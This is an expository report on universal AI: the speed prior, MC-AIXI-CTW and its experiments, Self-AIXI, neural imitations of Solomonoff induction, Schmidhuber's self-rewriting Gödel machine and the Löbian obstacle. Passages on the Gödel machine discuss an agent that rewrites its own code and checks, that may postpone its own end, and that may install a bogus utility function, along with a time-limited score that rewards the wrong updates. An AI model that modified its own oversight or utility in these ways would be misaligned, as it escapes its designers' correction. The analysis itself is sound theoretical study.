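- Large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources. In the lecture, Schmidhuber allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work, but not universal ones that could break cryptographic codes.
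- Algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well.

When Schmidhuber repeated these predictions in 2010, he acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for a hidden generator, perhaps because few people had looked for one. He also conceded that a search might find one, but that failure to find one by any fixed date would not refute the prediction. A large universal quantum computer that worked well would, however, refute his prediction about quantum computing.

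The forum post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* argues that, if we accept a prior that penalizes running time on an ordinary computer, the quantum phenomena already observed are evidence that ordinary computers can run quantum algorithms efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that they can, and anyone who shares this doubt should instead treat the phenomena as evidence against the prior.

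One could avoid the difficulty by choosing a quantum computer as the reference machine, but then the prior would no longer support the prediction about quantum computing. The choice of machine matters more for the speed prior than for M. Changing the machine alters the weights in M by at most a constant factor, but it may change running times by much more. A Turing machine with one tape may need n^2 steps for a computation that takes n steps on a machine with several tapes. A program that takes 2^40 steps on the machine with several tapes would then have its weight reduced by a factor of 2^40, and this factor grows with the running time.

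### What happens if the world is expensive

The speed prior's error bound depends on the logarithm of the running time, so the world can take far longer to compute than the prior assumes without doing much harm to the predictions. If the 100-bit program in the earlier example needed 2^1000 steps to print its first million bits, the bound for S would still allow only about 1,660 errors.

The guarantee disappears when the running time grows exponentially with the amount of data. If the program needs 2^n steps for n bits, the bound exceeds n and allows an error on every bit. A predictor can in fact make that many errors. Given any program that approximates S in exponential time, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability. A predictor that relies on this program is wrong on every bit, although M makes only a limited number of errors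 because the sequence is computable.

The speed prior therefore favors worlds that can be computed quickly, which Schmidhuber acknowledges is a bias. It also gives an infinite future a probability of zero. M favors worlds with short programs, but the disadvantage of a longer program is a fixed number of bits, which enough data can outweigh. Under the speed prior, the disadvantage of a slow world can grow as fast as the data, and then no amount of evidence is sure to overcome it.

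## MC-AIXI-CTW and other versions of AIXI that run

MC-AIXI-CTW is an approximation of AIXI that learns simple games on an ordinary workstation. AIXItl is also computable, but it runs every program up to a certain length in every cycle, which makes it far too slow to use. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces the two parts of AIXI's formula that take the most computation. It uses a mixture of small prediction trees in place of the sum over all environment programs, and random sampling of possible futures in place of the full look-ahead. MC stands for Monte Carlo, the usual name for methods that rely on random sampling. CTW stands for context tree weighting, a 1995 method for predicting sequences of bits.

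### Context tree weighting

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. The path from the root takes one branch if the last bit was a 1 and the other if it was a 0, then does the same with the bit before it, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. Branches can differ in length, so a tree may use one bit of context after a 1 and three bits after a 0.

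If *a* 0s and *b* 1s have followed a leaf's context so far, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + 1/2) / (*a* + *b* + 1). This is 1/2 before any data, 3/4 after a single 1 and 5/6 after two 1s.

Nobody knows in advance which tree suits an environment, so context tree weighting averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. A tree's prior weight halves with each additional node, except that leaves at the maximum depth don't count. Larger trees therefore get less weight, much as longer programs do in the universal prior.

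With D = 1 there are only two trees, each with a weight of 1/2. One consists of a single leaf and ignores the context. The other has one leaf for bits that follow a 0 and one for bits that follow a 1. Suppose the agent has seen the string 01010. The first bit serves only as context, so the trees assign probabilities to the remaining bits, 1010.

| Tree | Probability of 1010 | Share of the weight afterwards | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
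|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf | 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Two leaves | (1/2 · 3/4) · (1/2 · 3/4) = 18/128 | 6/7 | 5/6 |

The mixture predicts a 1 with probability 1/7 · 1/2 + 6/7 · 5/6, or about 0.79. After only four bits, most of the weight is on the tree that can represent the alternation.

For greater depths the algorithm never lists the trees. It stores a weighted probability P at every node n of one full tree of depth D:

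P(n) = 1/2 · KT(n) + 1/2 · P(n0) · P(n1),

where KT(n) is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that followed context n, and n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. At the maximum depth, P(n) is simply KT(n). The first term covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that continue. Every possible subtree on one side can occur with every possible subtree on the other, so the sum over all pairs equals the product of the two separate sums. The value at the root is the average over all the trees. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5, and each further level roughly squares the number.

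The update is fast because each new bit follows exactly one context of each length. The bit changes the counts at only D + 1 nodes (97 for D = 96), which lie on a single path from the root to the maximum depth. The algorithm then recalculates P along this path from the bottom up.

Veness and colleagues adapted the method to an agent by writing actions, observations and rewards as bits. The trees use actions as context but don't predict them. Each bit of the observation and reward has its own context tree, since the first bit of an observation may follow different rules from the last bit of a reward.

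### Looking ahead by sampling

The full look-ahead would still be too slow with this simpler model. In the cheese maze, one of the test tasks, an action takes 2 bits and a percept takes 9, so looking eight cycles ahead means considering 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, futures. While learning this task, MC-AIXI-CTW instead sampled 500 futures before each action.

The search, called ρUCT, builds a tree of possible histories. In each simulation it follows the existing tree from the present to its edge, adds one new node there, chooses random actions until it reaches the horizon, and then updates the average reward of every node on the path. The model supplies the percepts. Inside the tree, the search chooses the action a with the highest value of

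(average reward after a) + C · √(log T / T_a),

where the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of earlier visits to this point, T_a is the number of times the search tried a there, and C is a constant. Suppose that the search has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times with an average of 0.4. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the values are 0.83 and 1.08, so it tries the second action again. With C = 0.2 they are 0.65 and 0.54, and it continues with the first. A small C therefore produces a deep, narrow search.

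During a simulation, the program updates the context trees with the imagined percepts as if they were real, then reverses the updates. Its estimate of an action's value can therefore account for the information the action provides, as in AIXI. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that an exact look-ahead would give under the same model.

In practice the information has to lead to more reward within a horizon of 2 to 12 cycles, which is often too short. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent choose random actions with a probability that declines over time. In the cheese maze this probability starts at 99.9 per cent and is still about 37 per cent after 10,000 cycles.

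### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls around its cell, and several cells look alike. It earns 10 points for finding the cheese and loses 1 for each move and 10 for running into a wall. In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after one signal would lose 6.5 points on average, but opening it after two matching signals gains about 6.7, so the agent has to combine observations. The agent also played Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, against an opponent that used an optimal strategy.

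Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two earlier learning programs on the eight smaller tasks. U-Tree divides the history into states and splits a state when a statistical test suggests that this would improve the prediction of reward. Active-LZ uses a prediction method from data compression. The researchers let each program learn while exploring, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration.

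MC-AIXI-CTW matched or exceeded Active-LZ and U-Tree on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and noughts and crosses was too large for it because the program has to go through all possible percepts in every cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues had to write and tune their own version of U-Tree because none was public, and a better implementation might have done better.

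The table below gives the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed for what "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" describes as near-optimal performance. The last column shows the result of replacing ρUCT with a simpler planner, which averages the rewards from random futures after each possible first action, without building a search tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
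|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

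In Kuhn poker, the most the agent can earn against this opponent is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056, which rounds to the measured 0.06. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The agent's best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper in the next round. Scissors earns nothing on average, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and each of those losses makes the next round a certain win. One round in four is therefore a certain win, so the best possible average is 0.25 per round, which the agent reached.

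Careful planning made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, where the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. On the other tasks, an accurate model and a crude planner were nearly enough. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest selection of tasks. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for context tree weighting than for the planning method.

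The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent received 16 bits of observation about nearby walls, food and ghosts in view, but could not see the layout of the maze or the exact positions of the ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and its score improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the optimal score for this task, and Veness and colleagues report no results on it for the two rival programs.

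### What MC-AIXI-CTW gave up

AIXI learns to predict any computable environment, and its total squared prediction error in each one has a fixed limit. The corresponding theorem for MC-AIXI-CTW covers only environments whose rules don't change over time and whose next percept depends on a fixed number of recent cycles that fit within the maximum depth of the trees. In such an environment, the total squared prediction error grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle tends to zero.

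This excludes many simple programs. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so AIXI would soon predict them, but as far as anyone knows, the preceding 96 digits don't help predict the next one. The depth is also a severe limit in practice. A cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. This may partly explain the agent's behaviour in long corridors. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to deal with real images or sound.

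Even within this class, they don't fully prove that the agent learns to act optimally. Their theorem requires an environment where the agent can recover from any mistake, a countable set of models, and an exact look-ahead over the agent's whole remaining life. The counting rule allows uncountably many probabilities, so the set of models isn't countable, which they consider a technical gap. The agent's short horizon departs further from the theorem's conditions, and the forced random actions that compensate for it have no basis in AIXI's formula.

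### Adding models during learning

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes Φ-AIXI-CTW, a 2022 agent that extended the range of models. Its trees branch on yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of on the most recent bits, so a question such as "has the agent ever picked up the key?" can refer to an event thousands of cycles ago. With D questions, there are on the order of 2^(2^D) possible trees, and the algorithm still averages over them in time proportional to D. But the agent selects its questions at the start and can't change them, so more data won't help if the right question is missing.

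Their own agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, can receive new models from a human operator while it is running and discard old ones when memory runs out. A new model is hard to weight fairly. Each existing model's weight has been multiplied by the probability the model gave to every past reward, so the old weights may all be tiny. Suppose they started with a total of 1 and now add up to 1/1,000. A new model that entered with a weight of 0.25 would immediately have 99.6 per cent of the total without having predicted anything. The agent instead treats the new model as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the whole mixture, which scales its weight down to 0.25/1,000 and gives it a share of 20 per cent.

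Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on tasks including controlling an epidemic in a large network of contacts, and report that it adapted quickly to useful new models. They call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date. However, their guarantee is only relative to the best model the agent has been given. It depends on someone else to supply a good model, whereas AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis.

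### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Another approach removes the planning. Veness and colleagues had already taken a step towards this by using context tree weighting to predict which actions the search would choose, then simulating futures with the predicted actions instead of random ones. This clearly improved performance in the cheese maze.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use the search. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, the agent keeps a second mixture, over policies, and gives more weight to policies that predict its own actions well. For each possible next action, it estimates the reward it would earn if it took that action and then behaved as the mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. As the agent's choices improve, its predictions of its later choices also improve, which improves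 the estimates.

The earlier example with two environments shows what can go wrong. Action a always gives 0.5. Action b gives 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and the first try reveals which applies from then on. AIXI tries b if the horizon m exceeds 4, because it can count on using what it learns. Let s be the probability that Self-AIXI assigns to staying with b after a reward of 1, and suppose that it otherwise expects to return to a. It tries b only if

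m > 1 + 3/s.

With s = 1 this gives AIXI's threshold of 4, but with s = 0.1 the horizon must exceed 31 cycles. With s = 0 the agent never tries b. An agent that doesn't try b never observes how it would respond to the reward, so it may have no chance to correct s.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the definition of Self-AIXI beyond explicit mixtures. It also suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes how people plan, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

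*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that applies universal prediction directly to its total reward over the next H steps instead of modeling the environment. AIQI scales this total to between 0 and 1 and rounds it down to one of M levels. With M = 10, a scaled total of 0.57 becomes 0.5, and the rounding error is always below 0.1.

Self-AIXI and AIQI avoid the look-ahead, but neither is a practical program in its universal form, because a prediction that takes every computable hypothesis into account is incomputable.

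### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate the universal prior from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. They penalized each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol.

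The toy machine with four programs, from the start of the report, shows why this works. In 800 runs on coin tosses, about 400 print 11111111…, 200 print 10101010…, 100 print 11011011… and 100 print 11110000…. About 600 outputs begin with 11, and 500 of these continue with another 1. The average penalty is therefore lowest for a network that predicts a 1 after 11 with probability 5/6, which is also the prior's prediction. The network never has to calculate a program's weight, because the outputs of short programs occur more often in the training data.

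Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that such training leads to the universal prior as the amount of data and the limits on the programs grow without end, provided the network can represent the result and learns it. They also prove that favouring some programs over others preserves universality as long as every possible program has a nonzero probability. In their experiments, a better choice of probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

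In practice, the programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Training used 64 million sequences. For comparison, Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on random prediction suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. A large transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched context tree weighting, and a large LSTM, an older type with an internal memory, came close.

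There is no such standard for the output of random programs, since the universal prior is incomputable. All the networks did better than a baseline calculated from the programs that produced the data, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this baseline as rather loose. Transformers trained only on the output of random programs also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On sequences four times as long as those in training, however, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best on the suffix-tree data. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal. The networks also only predict, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

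### How errors in the imitation affect the guarantee

The convergence proof assumes a perfectly trained network. A 2026 review of this research, by Genewein and Grau-Moya (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, identifies imperfect training as an important open problem. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, provide a first answer. They suppose that the network's total penalty, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, is at most η bits above the minimum. In an environment with prior weight w, the total squared prediction error is then at most about

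1.1 · (log(1/w) + η/w).

For an environment of weight 2^-20 and a shortfall of only a hundredth of a bit, the usual bound for the exact mixture is about 14, while the bound for the network is about 11,500. The network's error is still finite in every environment, but its bound grows exponentially with the length of the environment's program.

Li and Teng show that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a sequence has an opening that occurs only once in a million outputs. A network could guess the 10,000 bits after this opening and match the mixture everywhere else. Its average penalty would rise by at most 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, so training would hardly penalize the guessing. In the environment that produces this sequence, the guesses would add 5,000 to the squared error.

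The extra error, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is only proportional to η. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail in a rare environment where the exact mixture would have learned quickly. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models with strong benchmark results do badly on some unusual tasks.

Li and Teng also cover tests in which some environments are up to C times as common as in training. The error bound then grows in proportion to log C + C · η. Suppose a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data but all of the test. C is then 1,000, and with η = 0.01 the second term is 10. Making these tasks ten times as common in training reduces that term to 1, provided that the network reaches the same η on the new data. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate more training data for important tasks that are otherwise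 rare.

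## The Gödel machine: Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself after a proof

A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. It may even rewrite the code that searches for proofs, which never changes in HSEARCH and AIXItl. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that the machine can compute only what an ordinary computer can. Any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when it runs the right software.

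### The parts of the machine

The initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computing time. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for improvements, using axioms that the designer supplies in six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step changes the machine's memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the address of the next instruction rises by 1 at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
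- Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond. They may allow every computable probability distribution, assume the speed prior, or describe a completely predictable world.
- General axioms cover arithmetic, probability and operations on strings.
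- Initial state axioms describe the memory at the start, including the machine's own code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The typical goal is to maximize

u(s, Env) = the expected sum of the rewards r(τ) from the present step to the end of the machine's life, T,

where s is the state of the machine and Env is the state of the environment. The expectation refers to a distribution μ, which may be an unknown member of the class that the environment axioms allow. The designer can choose a different formula, such as the reward in the worst case.

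The searcher constructs proofs by running programs called proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, but it has no instruction that could insert an invalid step. It can also turn an observation into a theorem, which allows the machine to use its experience in proofs. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique starts to read four bits of memory at step 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that they were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The steps in between are for checking that the bits can be read reliably and for reading the clock.

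### From a proof to a rewrite

A proof technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only if it has proved the target theorem:

u[s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1), Env(t1)] > u[s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 0), Env(t1)].

Here t1 is a time step, and switchbit is a bit of memory that determines whether the machine runs switchprog. The expression s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1) is the machine's state at step t1 with that bit set to 1. The theorem therefore means that, at step t1, switching has a higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

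Suppose the machine completes such a proof at step 1,000,000, and the theorem refers to t1 = 1,050,000. The rewrite then proceeds as follows:

1. An instruction called check() confirms that the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. A short built-in subroutine determines whether there is enough time to set switchbit before t1. If there isn't, the machine ignores the theorem and continues to search.
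3. If there is enough time, check() sets switchbit to 1, for example at step 1,020,000.
4. The machine waits until the clock has passed 1,050,000.
5. Switchprog takes control. It may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher, but not the clock or other parts of memory reserved for the hardware.

The time label t1 is necessary because the machine's state keeps changing while check() runs. Without it, the theorem might refer to a situation that no longer exists.

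### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, in a certain sense, this method does not miss a better improvement by greedily accepting the first one it finds. If the axioms are consistent, running a switchprog with a proved target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of continuing to search, which already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later, so if waiting for one of these were better, the target theorem would be false.

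For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and receives 1 unit of reward per hour. A candidate rewrite would double that rate but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would yield 2,000 units. If the searcher would otherwise take 100 hours to find a rewrite that yields 4 units per hour, waiting would yield 100 + 900 · 4 = 3,700 units, and the target theorem for the candidate is false. If the search would take 900 hours, waiting would yield only 900 + 100 · 4 = 1,300 units, and the theorem is true.

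A rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. Waiting for a better rewrite is less valuable when the searcher is slower, so a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal for a machine that searches badly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the left-hand side of the target theorem covers the machine's whole remaining life, including all later rewrites that the present one makes possible. In his view, the machine therefore needs no separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) applies the same reasoning to a rewrite that installs a bogus utility function with enormous rewards. The machine can't prove such a rewrite useful, because the target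 theorem measures the rewrite's value by the present utility function.

### How computing time and remaining life count

The Gödel machine's resource limits come from its utility function and hardware axioms, rather than from fixed bounds like the t and l of AIXItl. Time passes while the machine searches for proofs, and the utility function counts only the rewards still to come. Rewards can also depend on speed. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it receives a reward of 1/n if this takes n steps. The hardware axioms describe the available memory, so the machine can also use that limit in its proofs.

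The machine may also improve its own hardware. Schmidhuber imagines one with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster computers. If it receives no reward in those ten years, its rate of reward in the other 90 must rise by more than a ninth for this to be worthwhile. If it had only 15 years left, the rate in the remaining five would have to more than triple. In another version of the formula, Schmidhuber sums reward up to the expected end of the machine's life, which the machine may be able to postpone.

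Schmidhuber uses a simple example to compare the Gödel machine with AIXItl. Suppose the Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, and the highest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. AIXItl earns nothing during its setup phase, which can take more than 10^300 steps. If the machine runs for a trillion steps and each step of pressing earns 1, AIXItl alone earns nothing. A Gödel machine that finds the right proof after a billion steps and then starts pressing earns 999 billion. The proof can be short because nothing earns more than pressing the lever, so waiting for another rewrite can only lose reward. In such an environment, the machine may even delete its proof searcher.

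The example shows that a utility function can account for a delay that the O() notation hides. But the machine succeeds because its axioms describe the lever, and a designer who can write these axioms could also write a program that presses it. So the example is weak evidence that the machine would find improvements its designer doesn't already know.

### How the machine searches for proofs

Schmidhuber's initial searcher, BIOPS (bias-optimal proof search), applies Levin search to proof techniques, with the same phases as SEARCH. In phase i, each technique w runs for up to 2^i · P(w) steps, where P(w) is its probability, and BIOPS then undoes the technique's changes to the working memory. HSEARCH and AIXItl instead list proofs by length. BIOPS can find some long proofs much sooner than they can, because a short technique may generate a long proof, for example by repeating the same argument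 for thousands of cases.

Like Levin search, BIOPS is asymptotically optimal. If a technique w needs f steps to produce a proof, BIOPS needs on the order of f / P(w) steps. Schmidhuber proves this for techniques whose speed doesn't depend on when they start. (The condition is necessary because a technique can read inputs that change over time.)

Suppose the language has 64 equally likely instructions, and the right technique consists of five instructions and takes 1,000 steps. Its probability is 64^-5, or 2^-30, so it finishes in phase 40. The phases up to and including that one take at most about 2.2 trillion steps in total, not counting the time for undoing changes, or about 37 minutes at a billion steps a second. With ten instructions, the probability is 2^-60 and the limit rises to about 75,000 years.

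If the searcher is still in place after the first rewrite, it can use OOPS to build on earlier proof techniques. The design does not require BIOPS, however, because the global optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher.

### Hidden constants in fixed and changeable searchers

Schmidhuber considers fixed search code the main weakness of the earlier methods. He says their hidden constants are typically much larger than 10^1000 and that no amount of experience can reduce them.

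| Method | What it looks for | Cost hidden by the O() notation |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | An answer that passes a quick check | A factor of 2^l(p) for each new problem |
| HSEARCH | A program that is provably correct and fast on all inputs | A proof search for each new function |
| AIXItl | Programs that provably don't overrate themselves | The setup phase, then a factor of 2^l in every cycle |
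| Gödel machine | A rewrite that provably raises utility | A factor of 1/P(w), until a rewrite improves the searcher |

HSEARCH also proves more than it needs to. To factor a single number, it searches for a program that provably factors every number, whereas a Gödel machine needs to prove only what affects its own utility. AIXItl can handle lifelong reward, which Levin search can't, but it maximizes only expected reward, and its prior over environments must be enumerable. The Gödel machine accepts any utility function that the designer can write formally.

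The Gödel machine can therefore escape a constant that the others can't, but only after its initial searcher has found at least one proof at the original speed. If the first useful proof takes 10^1000 steps, the ability to speed up later searches is worthless. The design has a practical advantage only if small improvements with quickly found proofs come first and make larger improvements feasible.

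### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that a consistent axiom system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. He replies that people are no better off, because they can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This argument is not quite convincing, since people often adopt a method after testing it, without proof.

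Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study gates, which are programs that accept or reject proposed updates to an agent. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete, even in their simplest case, where a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise.

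Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update itself. The update prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Suppose the present program scores 0. A sound gate has to reject the update, since an accepted update would print 0 and be no improvement. The update then prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that is sound but incomplete, and prove that it misses infinitely many improvements. One can confirm that a new program prints 1 by running it until it does, but there is no general way to confirm that the old program never will, so no computer can list all the real improvements. A computer can list all those that a given axiom system proves. If the machine missed only finitely many, adding them to that list by hand would produce a complete list of real improvements,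 which no computer can generate.

A similar objection comes from Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He adds that scientists regularly prove useful properties of particular programs. Moser and colleagues also stress that their impossibility results concern the worst case and don't rule out self-improvement.

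They also show that a gate can be sound and complete if the score has a time limit. When the score counts only what a program prints within T steps, and the list of proposed updates is finite, the gate can run each update for T steps. The troublesome update no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps. This supports Schmidhuber's reply in principle, since a finite life is also a time limit. But a machine can't simulate each candidate for the rest of its life and still have time to use the result, so it has to rely on short proofs.

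A shorter time limit would reduce the computation needed to check each update, but it can reward the wrong changes. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but slightly exceeds the time limit on each, so its score under the limit is 0. Each update then brings one task within the limit but makes the agent unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. A Gödel machine that used this score as its utility function would have the same problem, even if every proof were correct.

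### The likely cost of the first useful proof

A target theorem is a statement about the machine's entire future, both with and without the rewrite. In the earlier example, the rewrite that doubled the earnings and deleted the searcher was worth making only if the old searcher would take more than about 667 hours to find the better rewrite. Proving this may require predicting what the old searcher will find, and the obvious way to do that is to run the search.

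Schmidhuber replies that the proof only has to establish which option is better, without calculating either utility. He expects that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worthwhile, because the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's life. He also expects limited rewrites to have easier proofs than complete ones. For example, if it is 8 p.m., the shops close at 8.30 and an agent has no food at home, it can prove that it should leave now and work out the best route later. For such cases he offers a relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥" and allows any rewrite that provably does no harm.

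Schmidhuber responded in 2006 to the objection that automated theorem proving is hard. He said that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated search. But in that proof, people had reduced the problem to a long list of cases for a computer to check. BIOPS, the Gödel machine's proof search method, would have to find the whole argument. With 64 equally likely instructions, each additional instruction in the proof technique multiplies the search time by 64.

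Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems to include as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. This choice could determine whether the machine ever rewrites itself. Until it finds a proof, it behaves like its initial problem solver, with less computing time because the proof searcher uses some of it.

### When the axioms don't fit the world

The global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that the lever will always give a reward, the machine may validly prove that it should delete everything except the code for pressing it. If the real lever breaks after 1,000 presses, the machine will keep pressing it for the rest of its life and get no more reward. The theorem therefore applies to the real world only if the axioms about that world are true.

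*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises this objection to proof-based agents in general. Such agents have to assume a prior distribution over environments, and the choice of prior is arbitrary, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. They can prove statements without assumptions about the environment only in pure mathematics.

Schmidhuber replies that the designer can add the standard axioms of probability and let the machine prove theorems about expected reward, as machine learning researchers regularly do for uncertain environments. He gives a similar answer for a world that no program can compute, since physicists use finite formulas and proofs to reason about incomputable real numbers.

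These replies show that a formal system can describe uncertainty, but not that the description is correct. The designer could reduce the risk of error by assuming only that the environment is computable, but then the machine could hardly ever prove that a rewrite is useful. The proof would have to cover every computable environment, and in some of them exactly that rewrite lowers the reward. The designer then has to add a prior over environments, and a proof about average results depends on that prior. Stronger axioms make proofs easier to find but do more damage if they are wrong.

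### Trusting a successor with the same proof system

Many useful rewrites would keep a proof searcher with the same axioms, so their value depends on the later rewrites that the new searcher will allow. The machine can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true. It therefore can't conclude that the successor's changes will be useful just because the successor must first prove that they are.

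The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If an axiom system of the usual strength can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every S could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, a machine considering a change to its code can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound.

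Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that "tile", meaning that each builds a successor with the same important properties. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker axiom system, but the system gets weaker with every rewrite. Suppose the first agent has ten extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound. If each successor has one fewer, none are left after ten rewrites. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which every agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

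The opposite mistake is to trust successors too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the result the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the task for later. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. In the formal model they study, simple approaches lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle. MIRI, the research institute where both worked, stated in a published summary that the Löbian obstacle can prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

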